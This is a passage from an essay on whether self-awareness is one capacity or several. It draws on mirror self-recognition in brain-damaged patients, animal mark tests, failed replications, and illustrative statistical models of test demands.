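If the two-factor account is right, FE and TH lost some other self-knowledge along with mirror recognition. A man who insists that there is a stranger in his mirror has also failed to notice that he can no longer recognise himself, which is a failure of metacognition.

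This also weakens an argument in *Mirrors, Misidentification, and the Sense of the Self*, which objects to Gallup's description of self-recognition as an inference about whose reflection one is seeing. The paper argues that people ordinarily just see themselves, using a practical skill, and that FE had lost this skill while keeping his concept of himself and his ability to reason. The claim about ordinary self-recognition seems right for most people brushing their hair in a mirror. But if FE was also bad at rejecting implausible ideas, his reasoning was not intact, and better reasoning might have corrected his mistake.

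### Not recognising faces

People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, show how reasoning could help someone identify their own reflection. According to The Psychologist, they have trouble recognising faces explicitly but keep implicit feelings about them, so they can correctly guess which faces belong to people they know. Suppose Ruth has prosopagnosia and sees a woman in her bathroom mirror. The face may mean nothing to her, but she knows that she is bad at faces, that she is standing at a mirror, and that the woman lifts a toothbrush whenever she does. She can work out that the woman is her reflection, so if she saw paint on the woman's nose, she would wipe her own.

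Ruth would pass the mark test without recognising her face, so she would not count as having lost mirror self-recognition, even though her problem with faces might resemble FE's. Unlike FE, she knows about her problem and can work around it. In people, metacognition can help someone pass a mirror test, which is almost the reverse of Gallup's idea that the mirror test detects metacognition.

Recognition can also come back. Discover's *the man who saw his double in the mirror* describes Mr B, who believed his reflection was his double. His belief is closer to Capgras delusion than FE's is, because he thought the man in the mirror looked exactly like him. Three months later the delusion had gone, and Mr B explained that his double had left. He may have stopped seeing a double without realising that there had never been one, in which case he recognised his reflection again before he regained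 full insight into his illness.

### Alzheimer's disease

Osawa, Maeshima and colleagues (2020), in *Dementia with aphasia and mirror phenomenon*, cite studies of dementia and brain injury in which 2.3% to 5.4% of patients treated their reflections as other people. They also cite work on Alzheimer's disease showing that patients usually recognise themselves in the earlier stages and are more likely to fail as the dementia becomes more severe. FE and TH were exceptions, as they failed to recognise themselves at an early stage.

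Osawa and colleagues followed one woman through this decline. Doctors first saw her at 68, when she had begun to burn food while cooking but scored 28 out of 30 on a standard test of mental function. By 72 she had trouble finding words and did not know the date or where she was, but she could still recognise faces. At 76 she was getting lost in familiar places. At 77 she started talking to her reflection, asking it "Who are you?" and chatting for 15 to 30 minutes at a time. She paused for replies, laughed, and seemed satisfied afterwards.

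She could still recognise her husband and the medical staff, both in person and in mirrors, so a general problem with faces or mirrors does not explain her mistake. But she also began talking to people in magazines at about the same time, which suggests a wider confusion between images and real people. She continued to wash, dress and look after herself, which requires some practical knowledge of her own body. It is much harder to tell what she knew of her own mind, because her illness had damaged her language so badly that she could hardly hold a conversation with a real person.

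Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003) described a woman with Alzheimer's disease who had kept a different kind of self-knowledge. She could still describe her personality consistently, but her description fitted the person she had been before her illness better than the person she had become. She seemed to have kept her old knowledge of herself but lost the ability to update it. Other people with Alzheimer's disease describe many of their traits accurately, and where they are wrong, they too tend to describe their former selves.

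This case shows that people can know what they are like after losing much of their memory. It does not show that they can know this after losing mirror self-recognition, because a personality questionnaire does not test whether someone recognises her reflection. Memory loss might, however, cause someone to fail the mirror test by leaving her with an outdated idea of how she looks. A woman who remembers herself as she was at 40 could easily take the old woman in the mirror for somebody else. If so, she might still recognise an old photograph of herself immediately.

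### Recognising the reflection but not the problem

In the opposite pattern, a person would pass a mirror test but have lost other self-knowledge. The most thoroughly studied candidate is a man known as R, or Roger. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues tested him when he was 57 and reported the results in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate* (2012). A viral brain infection in 1980 had destroyed about 90% of his insula, which receives signals from inside the body, and about 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, which helps monitor conflict and mistakes. It had also damaged much of the middle of his frontal lobes and the regions he needed to form new memories. Various researchers had proposed that the insula and these frontal regions were essential for self-awareness.

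R's amnesia made him a good subject for a mark test. An experimenter pretended to brush something off his nose with a tissue, leaving black eye shadow on his nose. R went on telling jokes and did not touch his nose for the next 15 minutes, by which time he would have forgotten the tissue. When he returned to the mirror, he noticed the mark, wiped it off and wondered aloud how it had got there, then fixed his hair.

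He also made no mistakes with 32 photographs, 16 of which included him at ages from 5 to 55, even though some were taken decades after his amnesia began. But when the team cropped the pictures to leave only the faces, he identified himself in just eight of 16, so he must have been relying partly on hair, clothes or setting. Like Ruth, he had some trouble with his own face but none with mirrors.

R's case is good evidence that mirror self-recognition can survive severe memory loss. He could not add new events to the story of his life, so he had lost part of what DeGrazia calls narrative identity. Philippi and colleagues concluded that his metacognitive abilities were intact and his view of himself was stable, so he is not an example of mirror recognition without metacognition. His brain also had about three decades to adapt, so the damaged regions may still play a part in self-awareness in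 healthy people.

R's damage was worse on the right, which fits poorly with the popular idea that the right hemisphere is the centre of self-awareness. But most of the cortex at the back of his brain had survived. In Osawa's patient, blood flow had fallen in the right temporal and parietal lobes by the time she stopped recognising herself in the mirror, so damage further back may matter more for this ability.

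Anosognosia is a better place to look for poor metacognition. People with this condition are partly or completely unaware of a problem caused by their brain damage. A man with a paralysed left arm might say that the arm is fine and try to pick up a tray with both hands. Al Awadhi, Kiss-Bodolay and colleagues (2025), in *Human self and Neurosurgery*, report that patients are often unaware of one problem but aware of others. They cite a study of 98 people with slow-growing brain tumours in which 17 were either unaware of a deficit or unconcerned about it.

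Patients can be wrong about a paralysed arm in two ways. A patient with somatoparaphrenia may realise that the arm doesn't move but deny that it is hers, while one with anosognosia may accept that it is hers but believe that it moves. Coltheart and colleagues suggest that the patient with somatoparaphrenia still gets feedback from the arm and the patient with anosognosia does not. If they are right, brain damage can impair one part of bodily self-awareness and spare another.

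Frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front and sides of the brain, often destroys insight early. Patients overrate their good qualities and play down their bad ones, and they are worse than people with Alzheimer's disease at monitoring their own memory. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* links damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with poor awareness of cognitive problems in people with head injuries, strokes or degenerative diseases. Some of the experiments on monkeys' confidence point to the same region.

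Most people with anosognosia or frontotemporal dementia probably recognise themselves in mirrors. Doctors and relatives would probably notice if they didn't, and the mirror sign seems to be rare. But this is an assumption, since researchers tested these patients mainly for insight. Mark-test results from the same people would be better evidence.

### How strong is the double dissociation?

FE and TH had lost mirror self-recognition but could still talk about themselves. Patients with anosognosia have lost insight into some of their own problems, but most can presumably still recognise themselves in a mirror. Together, these cases look like a double dissociation between mirror self-recognition and metacognition, but the evidence is uncertain in both directions, because FE and TH lacked insight into their own mistake and mirror self-recognition in patients with anosognosia is mostly assumed.

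Dementia makes the mirror sign, the failure to recognise one's own reflection, harder to interpret because it rarely damages one ability at a time. But it can't explain every case. Villarejo and colleagues (2011) reported a patient without dementia who had damage to the right hemisphere and both frontal lobes, and Rong, Issac and colleagues (2020) described a patient with schizophrenia who had trouble recognising mirror images. Doctors write up patients because they are unusual, so a few case reports can't show how often mirror recognition fails while other self-knowledge survives.

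The measures differ too. Most of what we know about FE's remaining self-knowledge comes from conversation, R took a battery of tests, and researchers often measure anosognosia by comparing a patient's account with a carer's. Giving all these patients a mark test and a version of the monkeys' betting task would make the comparison much fairer. Suppose one patient took his reflection for a stranger but bet sensibly on his memory-test answers, while another wiped the mark off her nose but bet heavily on answers that were mostly wrong. Those two patients would be far more convincing evidence of a dissociation than the present cases.

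The evidence better supports two less ambitious conclusions. A person can fail to recognise his reflection and still report feelings as his own, so failing a mirror test does not show that someone lacks self-awareness. Someone with very little memory of recent decades can also pass a mark test, so passing does not show that a person has a continuing life story. The first conclusion counts against inferring that a macaque has no self because it fails the test. It does not refute Gallup's claim that an animal needs a sense of self to recognise its reflection, because FE may have had a sense of self and lost something else that recognition requires.

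### What adult brain damage cannot show

Even a perfect double dissociation in adults would not show that the two abilities evolved or developed separately. For example, a stroke can leave a woman unable to read but still able to speak as well as before. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so reading can't have evolved as a separate ability, and she probably learned to read by connecting letters with the sounds of words she could already say. By the time of the stroke, though, her brain handled reading partly separately from speech.

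*Exploring Self-Consciousness From Self- and Other-Image Recognition in the Mirror* (Keromnes, Chokron and colleagues, 2019) describes a sequence in which children first identify themselves in a mirror, then recognise a lasting self in photographs and films, and later think about how others see them. The earlier steps might help a child reach the later ones, but an adult who has reached them all could lose the first and keep the rest, just as someone who learned to read by sounding out words can still read after becoming deaf.

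People blind from birth are more relevant to how these abilities develop. They never learn to recognise a reflection, but they grow up knowing their own thoughts and understanding that other people can see them. So a child doesn't need experience with mirrors to acquire the other kinds of self-knowledge. But blind children may still have whatever sense of themselves sighted children use to recognise their reflection, and lack only the sight to apply it.

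## Do the mismatches show separate capacities or only different test demands?

Few patients who have lost one kind of self-knowledge have been tested for the others, and the evidence from animals has similar gaps. In the table below, "passed" means that a good number of animals have done what the test requires, whatever the explanation. "Mixed" means that the results conflict or are too weak to classify, and "untested" means that nobody appears to have published a suitable test. The mirror column leaves out animals trained to pass.

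| Species | Mirror | Own size or weight | Own uncertainty | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Gorilla | Mixed | Passed | Passed | Mixed |
| Rhesus macaque | Failed | Untested | Passed | Passed |
| Dog | Failed | Passed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Asian elephant | Mixed | Passed | Untested | Mixed |
| Cleaner wrasse | Passed | Mixed | Untested | Mixed |

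Some researchers would fill in the mirror column differently. *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror* (2023) credits macaques, capuchins, spider monkeys, zebra finches and pigeons with a partial form of mirror self-recognition. A single entry in the column can also cover very different behaviour. The gorilla reports collected by Murray and colleagues include two males that displayed and splashed at their reflections in a pool, and a 12-year-old female that used a mirror to examine herself although she had only 25 minutes with it.

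### Do the results fit on one scale?

Suppose a swimming club tests its members at 50 and 200 metres. Lena passes only the 50-metre test, and Omar passes both. If the results depend only on stamina, then for any two members, one will have passed every test that the other has. Psychologists call this pattern a Guttman scale. If the club adds a diving test, which Lena passes and Omar fails, each has passed a test the other failed, and no single ranking of swimmers can explain the results.

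If self-awareness were a single quantity and each test required a certain amount of it, then for any two species, one would pass every test the other passes. Macaques and wrasses would be a counterexample only if wrasses cannot monitor their uncertainty, which nobody has tested. If they can, they would pass both the uncertainty test and the mirror test while macaques pass only the first, which is compatible with a single scale.

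Every clear failure in the table is in the mirror column, so the results so far fit a single scale on which the mirror test is the hardest. This scale would put wrasses, which are reef fish, level with chimpanzees and above macaques and dogs. That seems odd, but nothing in the table contradicts it. If the scale is right, wrasses should pass a fair test of uncertainty monitoring, because macaques do and it is the easier test. If wrasses failed, each species would pass a test that the other fails, which would be hard to explain with a single scale.

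### How one capacity can produce opposite results

Even a complete counterexample would not prove that there are two capacities. Imagine a species of monkey and a species of fish, and suppose that 70% of the animals in each have a single capacity for self-awareness. Those without it fail every test. Those with it pass if the test suits them, and the share of them that do so is the test's fit for that species. The chance that an animal passes is then:

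pass probability = capacity × fit

The mirror test suits the monkeys badly (a fit of 0.05) because they dislike looking at faces. The uncertainty test suits the fish equally badly because they can't work the joystick. Each species does much better on the other test, which has a fit of 0.9.

| | Mirror test | Uncertainty test |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| Fish | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 |

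Out of 100 monkeys, about 63 would pass the uncertainty test and three or four would pass the mirror test. The fish would show the opposite pattern. This would be a double dissociation, even though both species have the same capacity to the same degree.

Separate capacities could produce the same scores, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. Suppose the mirror test has a fit of 0.9 for the monkeys as well, but only 3.9% of them have the capacity it requires. Their pass rate would again be 0.039 × 0.9 = 0.035.

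The fits in this example are made up, and people who use task demands to explain real results risk making them up too. Anyone can explain away a failure by claiming that the test must have suited the animal badly. To test this claim, researchers have to measure the fit separately, or change it and see whether the animal's performance changes.

### Changing one demand

If the monkeys fail mainly because the mirror test has a fit of 0.05, a version with a fit of 0.5 should raise their pass rate to 35%. If instead only 3.9% of them have the capacity, no improvement to the test can raise the pass rate above that.

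This effect was large in cleaner wrasse, which scraped at brown marks but ignored blue and green ones. The wild baboon study measured fit instead of changing it. The baboons touched 64.2% of the laser dots they could see directly, but only one of 135 they could see in a mirror. If interest in dots were the only demand, the fit would be about 0.64, and the share of baboons with the capacity would be about 0.007 ÷ 0.64, or 1%. Either hardly any baboons can recognise themselves or the test had another demand that most of them couldn't meet. Their short exposure to the mirrors is an obvious possible reason they couldn't meet it.

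Sometimes the mismatch remains even when the animals are used to mirrors. The marmosets that tried to lick chocolate cream off a mirror had plenty of experience with mirrors and could use them to find hidden food. Kohda and colleagues, who suspect that most failures on the mirror test are misleading, point out that nobody had first trained the marmosets to eat chocolate off parts of their bodies that they could see. But they accept that the result probably means marmosets don't recognise their own faces.

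A test can also have several demands. According to Khvatov, the mirror test requires an animal to rely on vision, be able to reach the mark, and go from examining its reflection to acting on what it sees. The animal also has to make sense of an upright reflective surface, which few animals encounter in nature. Suppose a fit of 0.05 comes from three demands, which 50%, 20% and 50% of the capable monkeys can meet (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05). A more interesting mark might raise the first figure to 100%. That would double the pass rate from 3.5% to 7%, a difference too small to notice in a study of ten monkeys. So when a better mark makes no visible difference, other demands may still be preventing capable animals from passing.

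### The Kenyan children

Some test demands are hard to foresee, even in humans. Western children usually begin to pass the mark test between 18 and 24 months. In *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition*, Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version to 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years. Only two passed or paid any attention to the mark. It is very hard to believe that the rest, some of them old enough for school, did not recognize themselves.

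Lack of experience with mirrors might explain the failures, although Priel and de Schonen reported in 1986 that Bedouin infants who had never seen a mirror passed at the same age as Israeli infants who had. Broesch's team suggested that compliance, which many non-Western cultures encourage in children, could also be a reason. A child might assume that the adult had put the mark there on purpose and leave it alone. In that case, the child would fail because of how they understood the social situation, not because they lacked self-awareness.

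Changing one demand of the mark test could test whether compliance explains the Kenyan children's failures. In a version given to other children, the experimenter first asked each child to help clean a spot off a doll's face, and more of them then passed. If Kenyan children cleaned the doll and also wiped their own faces, most of the original failures would clearly have been false negatives. If they cleaned the doll but still ignored their own marks, compliance would be a less convincing explanation.

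### Comparing individuals

If two tests depend on the same capacity, individuals that pass one should be more likely to pass the other. Comparing members of the same species helps because they have similar eyes, limbs and habits. But the comparison works only if both tests suit the species reasonably well.

In the example, suppose that both tests have a fit of 0.9 and that luck on one is unrelated to luck on the other. If both tests depend on a single capacity, 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 57 animals in 100, would pass both. If they depend on unrelated capacities, each with a pass rate of 63%, only about 40 would, a difference that is easy to detect. But if one of the fits is 0.05, the expected numbers fall to about three and two in 100, which would be hard to tell apart even in a study of several hundred animals. The data from the Dutch apes have this problem, because nearly all of the apes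 could open the box and hardly any used the mirror to examine themselves.

Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues, in *Cultural differences in self-recognition*, came closer to a fair comparison. They gave the mark test and the shopping-cart task to infants aged 15 to 18 months, 33 from rural Zambia, 31 from Dundee and 22 from Istanbul. The Scottish infants did better than the Zambian infants on the mark test but worse on the shopping-cart task. The Turkish infants did about as well as the Scottish infants on the mark test and as well as the Zambian infants on the shopping-cart task.

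This pattern is similar to that of the monkeys and the fish, but within one species. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since over 90% of the Scottish and Turkish infants regularly played with mirrors, compared with 15% of the Zambians. But it can't explain why the Zambians did better with the cart, because none of them had ever played with one and about half of the other infants had. Nine of the Zambian infants refused to go near the cart, compared with one infant in each of the other groups, so the Zambians who took the test may have been unusually bold.

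Ross and colleagues suggest that the tests suit different upbringings. The Scottish mothers mostly talked to their infants, while the Zambian mothers touched them more and guided their hands. A child raised the first way may learn to think of herself as a separate individual with her own appearance, which would help her recognize herself in a mirror. Her appearance doesn't matter in the cart task, where she has to take something to another person. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. How talkative or directive a mother was did not significantly predict her infant's results once the researchers accounted for where the family lived.

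Infants who passed one test were no more likely to pass the other. The correlation among the 74 infants who took both was 0.006, and no significant link appeared within any of the three groups. Moore and colleagues had found a moderate link in their own study, where some children were older. The new result makes it unlikely that the two tests mainly measure the same thing at this age, but a correlation of 0.2 could easily go undetected in a sample of 74. The infants were also at the youngest age at which children pass either test, so their behaviour may have varied from day to day. The people scoring the videos at first agreed only moderately about who had passed the cart task, which would further weaken any correlation.

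A positive correlation between mirror and uncertainty results wouldn't settle the question either, because general ability might explain it. Subias and colleagues recommend giving the same animals several kinds of uncertainty test and switching between them within a session, so that the animals can't rely on one habit. Adding a mirror task and an unrelated puzzle would also help. If the mirror and uncertainty results correlated more closely with each other than either did with the puzzle results, general ability alone couldn't explain the link.

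### Lesions and training

Selective brain damage can separate two abilities in an individual that used to have both. Disrupting the prefrontal cortex in monkeys separated metacognition from memory, but it could not separate metacognition from mirror self-recognition, because ordinary macaques do not recognize themselves in mirrors.

Experiments on trained macaques would provide much better evidence than human patients do about whether these capacities are separate. Researchers could teach a monkey to bet on its answers and to find marks on its face in a mirror, then temporarily disrupt its dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. If the two abilities are separate, it should bet badly but still touch the marks. On another day, they could disrupt the secondary somatosensory cortex, where Bretas's team found neurons that responded to the monkey's reflection, and see whether it bets well but fails to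 touch the marks. The same monkey would take both tests, so its eyesight, habits and training could not explain a double dissociation unless the disruption had affected them. Marks on its wrist would show whether it could still see a mark and reach for it.

Training also offers a way to compare the explanations. Macaques have been trained to match what they saw in a mirror with what they felt. If the training only removed an obstacle specific to mirrors, it should not have improved their judgments of their own uncertainty, but if it strengthened a general capacity for self-awareness, those judgments should have improved too.

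Rhesus macaques are poor subjects for this comparison because they are already good at uncertainty tests, whereas capuchins have much more room to improve. Researchers could give half of a group of capuchins the mirror training and teach the other half an equally demanding task unrelated to their bodies, to control for the possibility that any training might make a monkey more patient. If only the mirror group then began to decline difficult tests, that would be some of the best evidence so far for the one-capacity view. If neither group improved, we would learn less, because we would expect that result whether the capacities are separate or monkeys have a single capacity that some other difficulty keeps them from showing at the mirror.

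### When the result does not repeat

All these methods depend on the original results being sound, and some of the best-known bird results may not be. Two of five magpies passed the mark test in 2008, but none of eight passed when Soler and colleagues used a very similar procedure in 2020. According to *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, the eight birds preferred the mirror to a non-reflective board and directed more behavior at their own bodies in front of it. But they touched their marks mostly in front of the board, where they couldn't see them. Soler's group suggested that magpies may feel the stickers, or that the two earlier birds had passed by chance.

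The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If two of these 13 magpies would have passed regardless of who tested them, the chance that both would be among the first five is (5/13) × (4/12), or about 13%. Some magpies might therefore recognise themselves, but two birds are too few to support a claim about the species.

Results for house crows followed a similar pattern. In 2019, researchers reported that four of six had passed the mark test. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* describes an experiment with five other crows, none of which passed. These crows immediately removed stickers from their wings and bellies, so they didn't ignore stickers in general. Their stickers were also larger than those in the first study and more than twice as heavy.

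The second team also found problems with the earlier passes. Two of the four successful crows had hardly touched their marks. One of the other two had preened all over its body 82 times while getting used to the mirror, so it may have touched the mark during ordinary preening. But the first team used shorter sessions, and the crows in the second study rarely preened, so the second result doesn't prove that house crows can't recognise themselves. *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror*, published two years after the failed replication, still lists house crows as apparently capable of self-recognition, without a caveat.

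Inconsistent performance can create mismatches even when a test is good. Suppose a crow has a single capacity and passes any test of it 60% of the time. It will pass exactly one of two tests 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so nearly half of such crows would appear to have one kind of self-awareness without the other. Before treating a mismatch as a dissociation, researchers should repeat each test and check whether the same animals fail the same test again.

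### Could the macaques' failures be false negatives?

Kohda and colleagues think private self-awareness is probably a prerequisite for understanding other minds, and suggest that it is also one for metacognition and for mentally revisiting the past. An animal could still have private self-awareness without any of these abilities. If this is right and macaques have metacognition, then macaques are self-aware and the mark test has misled us about them for more than 50 years. Kohda and colleagues don't spell out this conclusion, but they suspect for other reasons that rhesus macaques are false negatives. Macaques avoid direct eye contact, so they may not look straight at their reflections. They also seem to test whether a reflection moves as they do, and they can use a mirror to find things. The group suspects that animals learn to use a mirror this way only after recognising themselves in it.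 That last idea is not very convincing. The group admits that the marmosets are evidence against it, and so are the rhesus monkeys that threatened the reflections of their own hands.

The argument from metacognition is better than just blaming the mirror test, because it gives an independent reason to think that macaques are self-aware. It also fits the variation among individuals. Kohda and colleagues report that only about 30% to 40% of great apes, elephants and magpies pass the test. They consider it irrational to conclude that one chimpanzee is self-aware and its companion is not, when the companion may just be less curious.

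A wrasse that failed an uncertainty test would not refute the argument made by Kohda's group, because an animal can have private self-awareness without metacognition. The failure would show that self-awareness doesn't fall on a single scale, but the group could accept that. An animal that had metacognition without private self-awareness would refute their argument.

Whether macaques are such an animal depends on what private self-awareness means. Kohda and colleagues usually describe it as having a mental representation of oneself, such as an image of one's own face. But a monkey could judge whether it remembers a picture by using something like Hampton's memory flag, and it isn't clear why that would require an image of itself. At one point, Kohda and colleagues instead write that animals with private self-awareness can understand causal relationships and have mental states. Metacognition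 probably requires that much, but so do many other abilities. According to *Through the looking glass*, a study of dolphins and mirrors, macaques and carrion crows show the same behavioural and neural signs of conscious perception as people do, although carrion crows fail the mark test. A crow that consciously sees a light has a mental state. If that is nearly enough for private self-awareness, the crow's failure on the mark test is also a false negative, but we no longer learn much from calling the crow self-aware.

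The narrower definition makes the claim about macaques testable. Macaques pick parasites and dirt out of one another's fur, so a mark that looks like a tick should matter to them as much as a brown dot does to a wrasse. Researchers could first check that a macaque removes a fake tick from its own wrist and from a companion's face. They could then give it months with mirrors at various angles, so that it never had to meet its own gaze, before putting a fake tick on its face. If it looked at the reflection long enough to see the tick but left it there, neither indifference nor gaze avoidance would explain the failure. Angled mirrors have not helped macaques so far, which already counts against gaze avoidance.

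Kohda's group could still reply that the macaque has a representation of itself but can't connect it with a mirror, much as the Shanghai team believes. The lesion experiment would help test this reply if researchers added tasks without mirrors, such as choosing a gap to fit through or picking out the monkey's own photograph. Suppose a trained macaque could do all of these, and disrupting part of its brain made it fail them all while it still saw, moved and recognised its companions normally. If it still declined memory tests it was likely to fail, it would be very hard to argue that metacognition depends on a representation of oneself.

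## Is self-awareness one capacity, a cluster or several unrelated things?

If a macaque could judge its own memory without any representation of itself, self-awareness would have at least two separable parts, but we still wouldn't know how they were connected. Self-awareness might be one capacity that every good test detects. It might be a cluster of abilities that often occur together because they share causes, although an animal can have some without the others. Or it might be several unrelated abilities that share a name.

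### What each view predicts

Suppose researchers give 200 monkeys a mirror test, a test of fitting through gaps and an uncertainty test. They have removed the obstacles specific to each test, so every monkey can see the mark, reach the gaps and work the joystick. They give each test twice. Because luck and mood affect the results, each test's first and second scores correlate at 0.6 rather than perfectly.

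If a single capacity produces all the scores, a monkey's mirror score should predict its gap score about as well as it predicts its score on a second mirror test, so all three tests should correlate with one another at about 0.6.

Even if the abilities are unrelated, test scores will still correlate slightly, because more intelligent monkeys will tend to do better on every test. If each test correlates with general intelligence at 0.4 and nothing else connects the tests, any two of them should correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

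A cluster should produce something in between. The correlations should also be uneven, because some abilities will share more causes than others.

| | Mirror and gaps | Mirror and uncertainty | Gaps and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capacity | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cluster (one example) | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated abilities | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have given a large group of animals a battery of tests like this. The middle row also shows a weakness of the cluster view, since many other sets of numbers would have fitted that view equally well. To make a more definite claim, its supporters have to explain what connects the capacities in the cluster.

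### What holds a cluster together?

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed the clearest version of this idea in the 1980s to explain natural kinds such as biological species, which he called homeostatic property clusters. On his account, the members of a kind tend to share a set of properties, but no single property is essential. The properties occur together because they have a common cause or because some help cause others.

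People with flu, for example, tend to have a fever, a cough and aching muscles because a virus causes all three. Someone who has the virus but no fever still has flu. Because the symptoms share a cause, a drug that stops the virus should relieve several of them at once.

In *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) welcomed this theory and contrasted it with family resemblance, Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that things that share a name may have only overlapping similarities. Chess and football both have a winner, and football and catch both use a ball, but no common cause keeps the features of games together. If "self-awareness" is a word like "game", we have no reason to expect an animal with one kind of self-awareness to have another.

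One possible shared cause is the ability to match movements an animal feels with movements it sees. This could help a chimpanzee both recognise its reflection and notice when someone is imitating it.

A single model of the body and its surroundings could support several abilities. An animal that moves has to distinguish the changes it causes from those that happen around it. DeGrazia discusses Andrew Barron and Colin Klein's proposal that an active animal can do this more efficiently by combining its senses in one model than by solving the problem separately for each sense. The same model could then help the animal fit through gaps and keep track of where it is.

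Frogs may not have such a model. They use one visual pathway to snap at prey and another to get around barriers. In a 1973 experiment that DeGrazia describes, surgically rewiring a frog's brain made the frog confuse left and right when detecting prey, but not when walking around objects. He cautions that this is just one experiment. Still, it shows how to test for a shared model, since damaging a model that two abilities depend on should impair both, and improving it should help both. A correlation between the abilities isn't enough, because good health or a stimulating upbringing could also make an animal better at both.

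### One capacity, with three different histories

Gallup's theory is the boldest version of the one-capacity view. As Kohda and colleagues summarise it, self-awareness evolved once, in an ancestor of the great apes, and an animal that has it can also think about its own past and future, attribute mental states to others and even reflect on death. The theory's strength is that it makes risky predictions. A sound pass of the mirror test by a species other than a great ape would refute the single origin, and an ape that recognised itself but had none of the other abilities would count against the claim that they occur together. The finding that wrasses scraped their throats after seeing marked photographs of themselves comes closest to refuting the single origin, but another research group needs to replicate it.

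De Waal calls this the "Big Bang" theory, but thinks self-awareness evolved gradually. He points to animals that fail the mark test but don't treat their reflections as strangers. When experimenters showed capuchins either a mirror or an unfamiliar monkey, females made about 38 times more eye contact with their reflections, and males about 11 times more. The difference appeared from the first exposure. A macaque's heart rate rises and then falls when it meets a stranger, but falls immediately when it sees a mirror.

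Frans de Waal compares self-awareness to an onion that grows layer by layer. He ranks apes highest but places no animal at zero, because even a monkey has to know whether a branch will carry its weight. Povinelli disagrees, holding that monkeys can manage in the trees without a concept of themselves.

The capuchin and macaque results are good evidence that animals understand mirrors to different degrees. They are much weaker evidence for a general scale of self-awareness, because nobody has shown that animals that react more sensibly to mirrors also know more about their bodies or minds. Mirror experiments also can't test the assumption that every animal has some self-awareness. Other experiments could still show that de Waal's scale is wrong, for instance if wrasses failed a fair test of uncertainty monitoring that macaques pass.

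Kohda and colleagues object that the gradual view doesn't explain why a few species pass the mark test while so many fail. Brain size once seemed a rough guide to which species pass, although it didn't easily explain why magpies pass and ravens and parrots fail, and it can't explain why the wrasse passes. Kohda and colleagues propose instead that private self-awareness was already present in a fish that lived before the ancestors of land vertebrates split from those of most modern fish.

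If great apes, elephants, dolphins, corvids and wrasses all recognise themselves, inheritance from a common ancestor is in one way the simpler explanation, because the ability would have evolved once rather than five times. But then the many vertebrates that fail the tests must have lost the ability or, as the researchers suspect, the tests must have failed to detect it.

Kohda and colleagues argue that the basis for a mental image of one's own face is widespread, because many fishes recognise one another's faces. But paper wasps recognise faces too, and if that ability evolved separately in wasps and fish, self-recognition could also have evolved more than once. They accept that the present evidence is compatible with separate origins, and suggest that a complex social life could have favoured self-awareness in some lineages. A cleaner wrasse, for example, can have up to 3,000 interactions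 a day with the fish it cleans, and it does better if it keeps track of how they respond to being cheated.

The shared-ancestor hypothesis is hard to refute if every failure might be a false negative. Researchers could avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a fair test. They could choose a dozen fish species that recognise faces and scrape off parasites, check that each reacts to a parasite-like mark it can see directly, and then repeat the mirror and photograph experiments. If nearly all passed, the hypothesis would be much more plausible. If only two or three distantly related species with unusually complicated social lives passed, separate origins would be more likely.

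A shared evolutionary origin would not show how many parts self-awareness has. Bats' wings and human hands evolved from the same ancestral limb, but flying and writing are separate abilities. Similarly, one ancient form of self-awareness could have evolved into several abilities that are now largely unrelated.

### What would count against the theories with several parts?

DeGrazia divides self-awareness into types but thinks they are related. He argues that an animal that remembers its experiences must be aware of some of its own mental states, because a memory would be useless if the animal did not recognise it as a memory. An animal that could relive a past event but was not aware of any of its own mental states would therefore be evidence against his view.

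Rats might seem to be such an animal, because DeGrazia cites evidence that rodents remember past episodes, while their results on uncertainty tests are mixed. He could reply that a rat may recognise a memory without being able to tell when it is unsure. It would also be hard to show that the rat was reliving an event rather than remembering its details.

In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) propose five dimensions along which conscious experience varies between species: the detail of perception, the richness of feelings such as pain and pleasure, how unified experience is at any moment, how integrated it is over time, and selfhood. They reject ranking animals on a single scale, the way doctors rank patients from coma to wakefulness, and think it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus.

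But they do put selfhood on a scale. At the lowest grade, an animal distinguishes what happens in its body from what happens outside it. At the next, it is aware of its body as an object that persists, which they think passing the mirror test plausibly requires. At the highest grade they describe, it is aware of itself as the subject of its own experiences. On self-awareness, then, this many-sided theory is quite close to de Waal's single scale.

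An animal that was aware of itself as a subject but not as a lasting body would contradict this order. Macaques are not a clear example, because they may well know about their own bodies despite failing mirror tests, and declining a hard test doesn't show that they think of themselves as subjects. If such an animal were found, Birch and colleagues could divide selfhood into smaller dimensions, as they suggest doing with perception if its components prove poorly correlated. That would be sensible, but it would also mean that nothing the animal did could refute their general framework.

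The pattern theory of self is even more accommodating, treating the self as a changing pattern of many aspects. Laurenzi, Raffone and colleagues (2025) apply it to other species in *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals*. They list nine aspects, including bodily processes, emotions, relationships with others, reflection, narrative, use of objects and social norms. Each comes in degrees, and none is necessary or more fundamental than the rest.

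They mention hermit crabs' use of shells in connection with the part of the self that extends into objects, and meerkats' help with one another's young in connection with norms. A crab could use a shell, and a meerkat could feed a pup, without any awareness of itself. Using these examples isn't necessarily a mistake, since the theory is about the self rather than self-awareness, but it means that evidence for an aspect of the self needn't be evidence of self-awareness.

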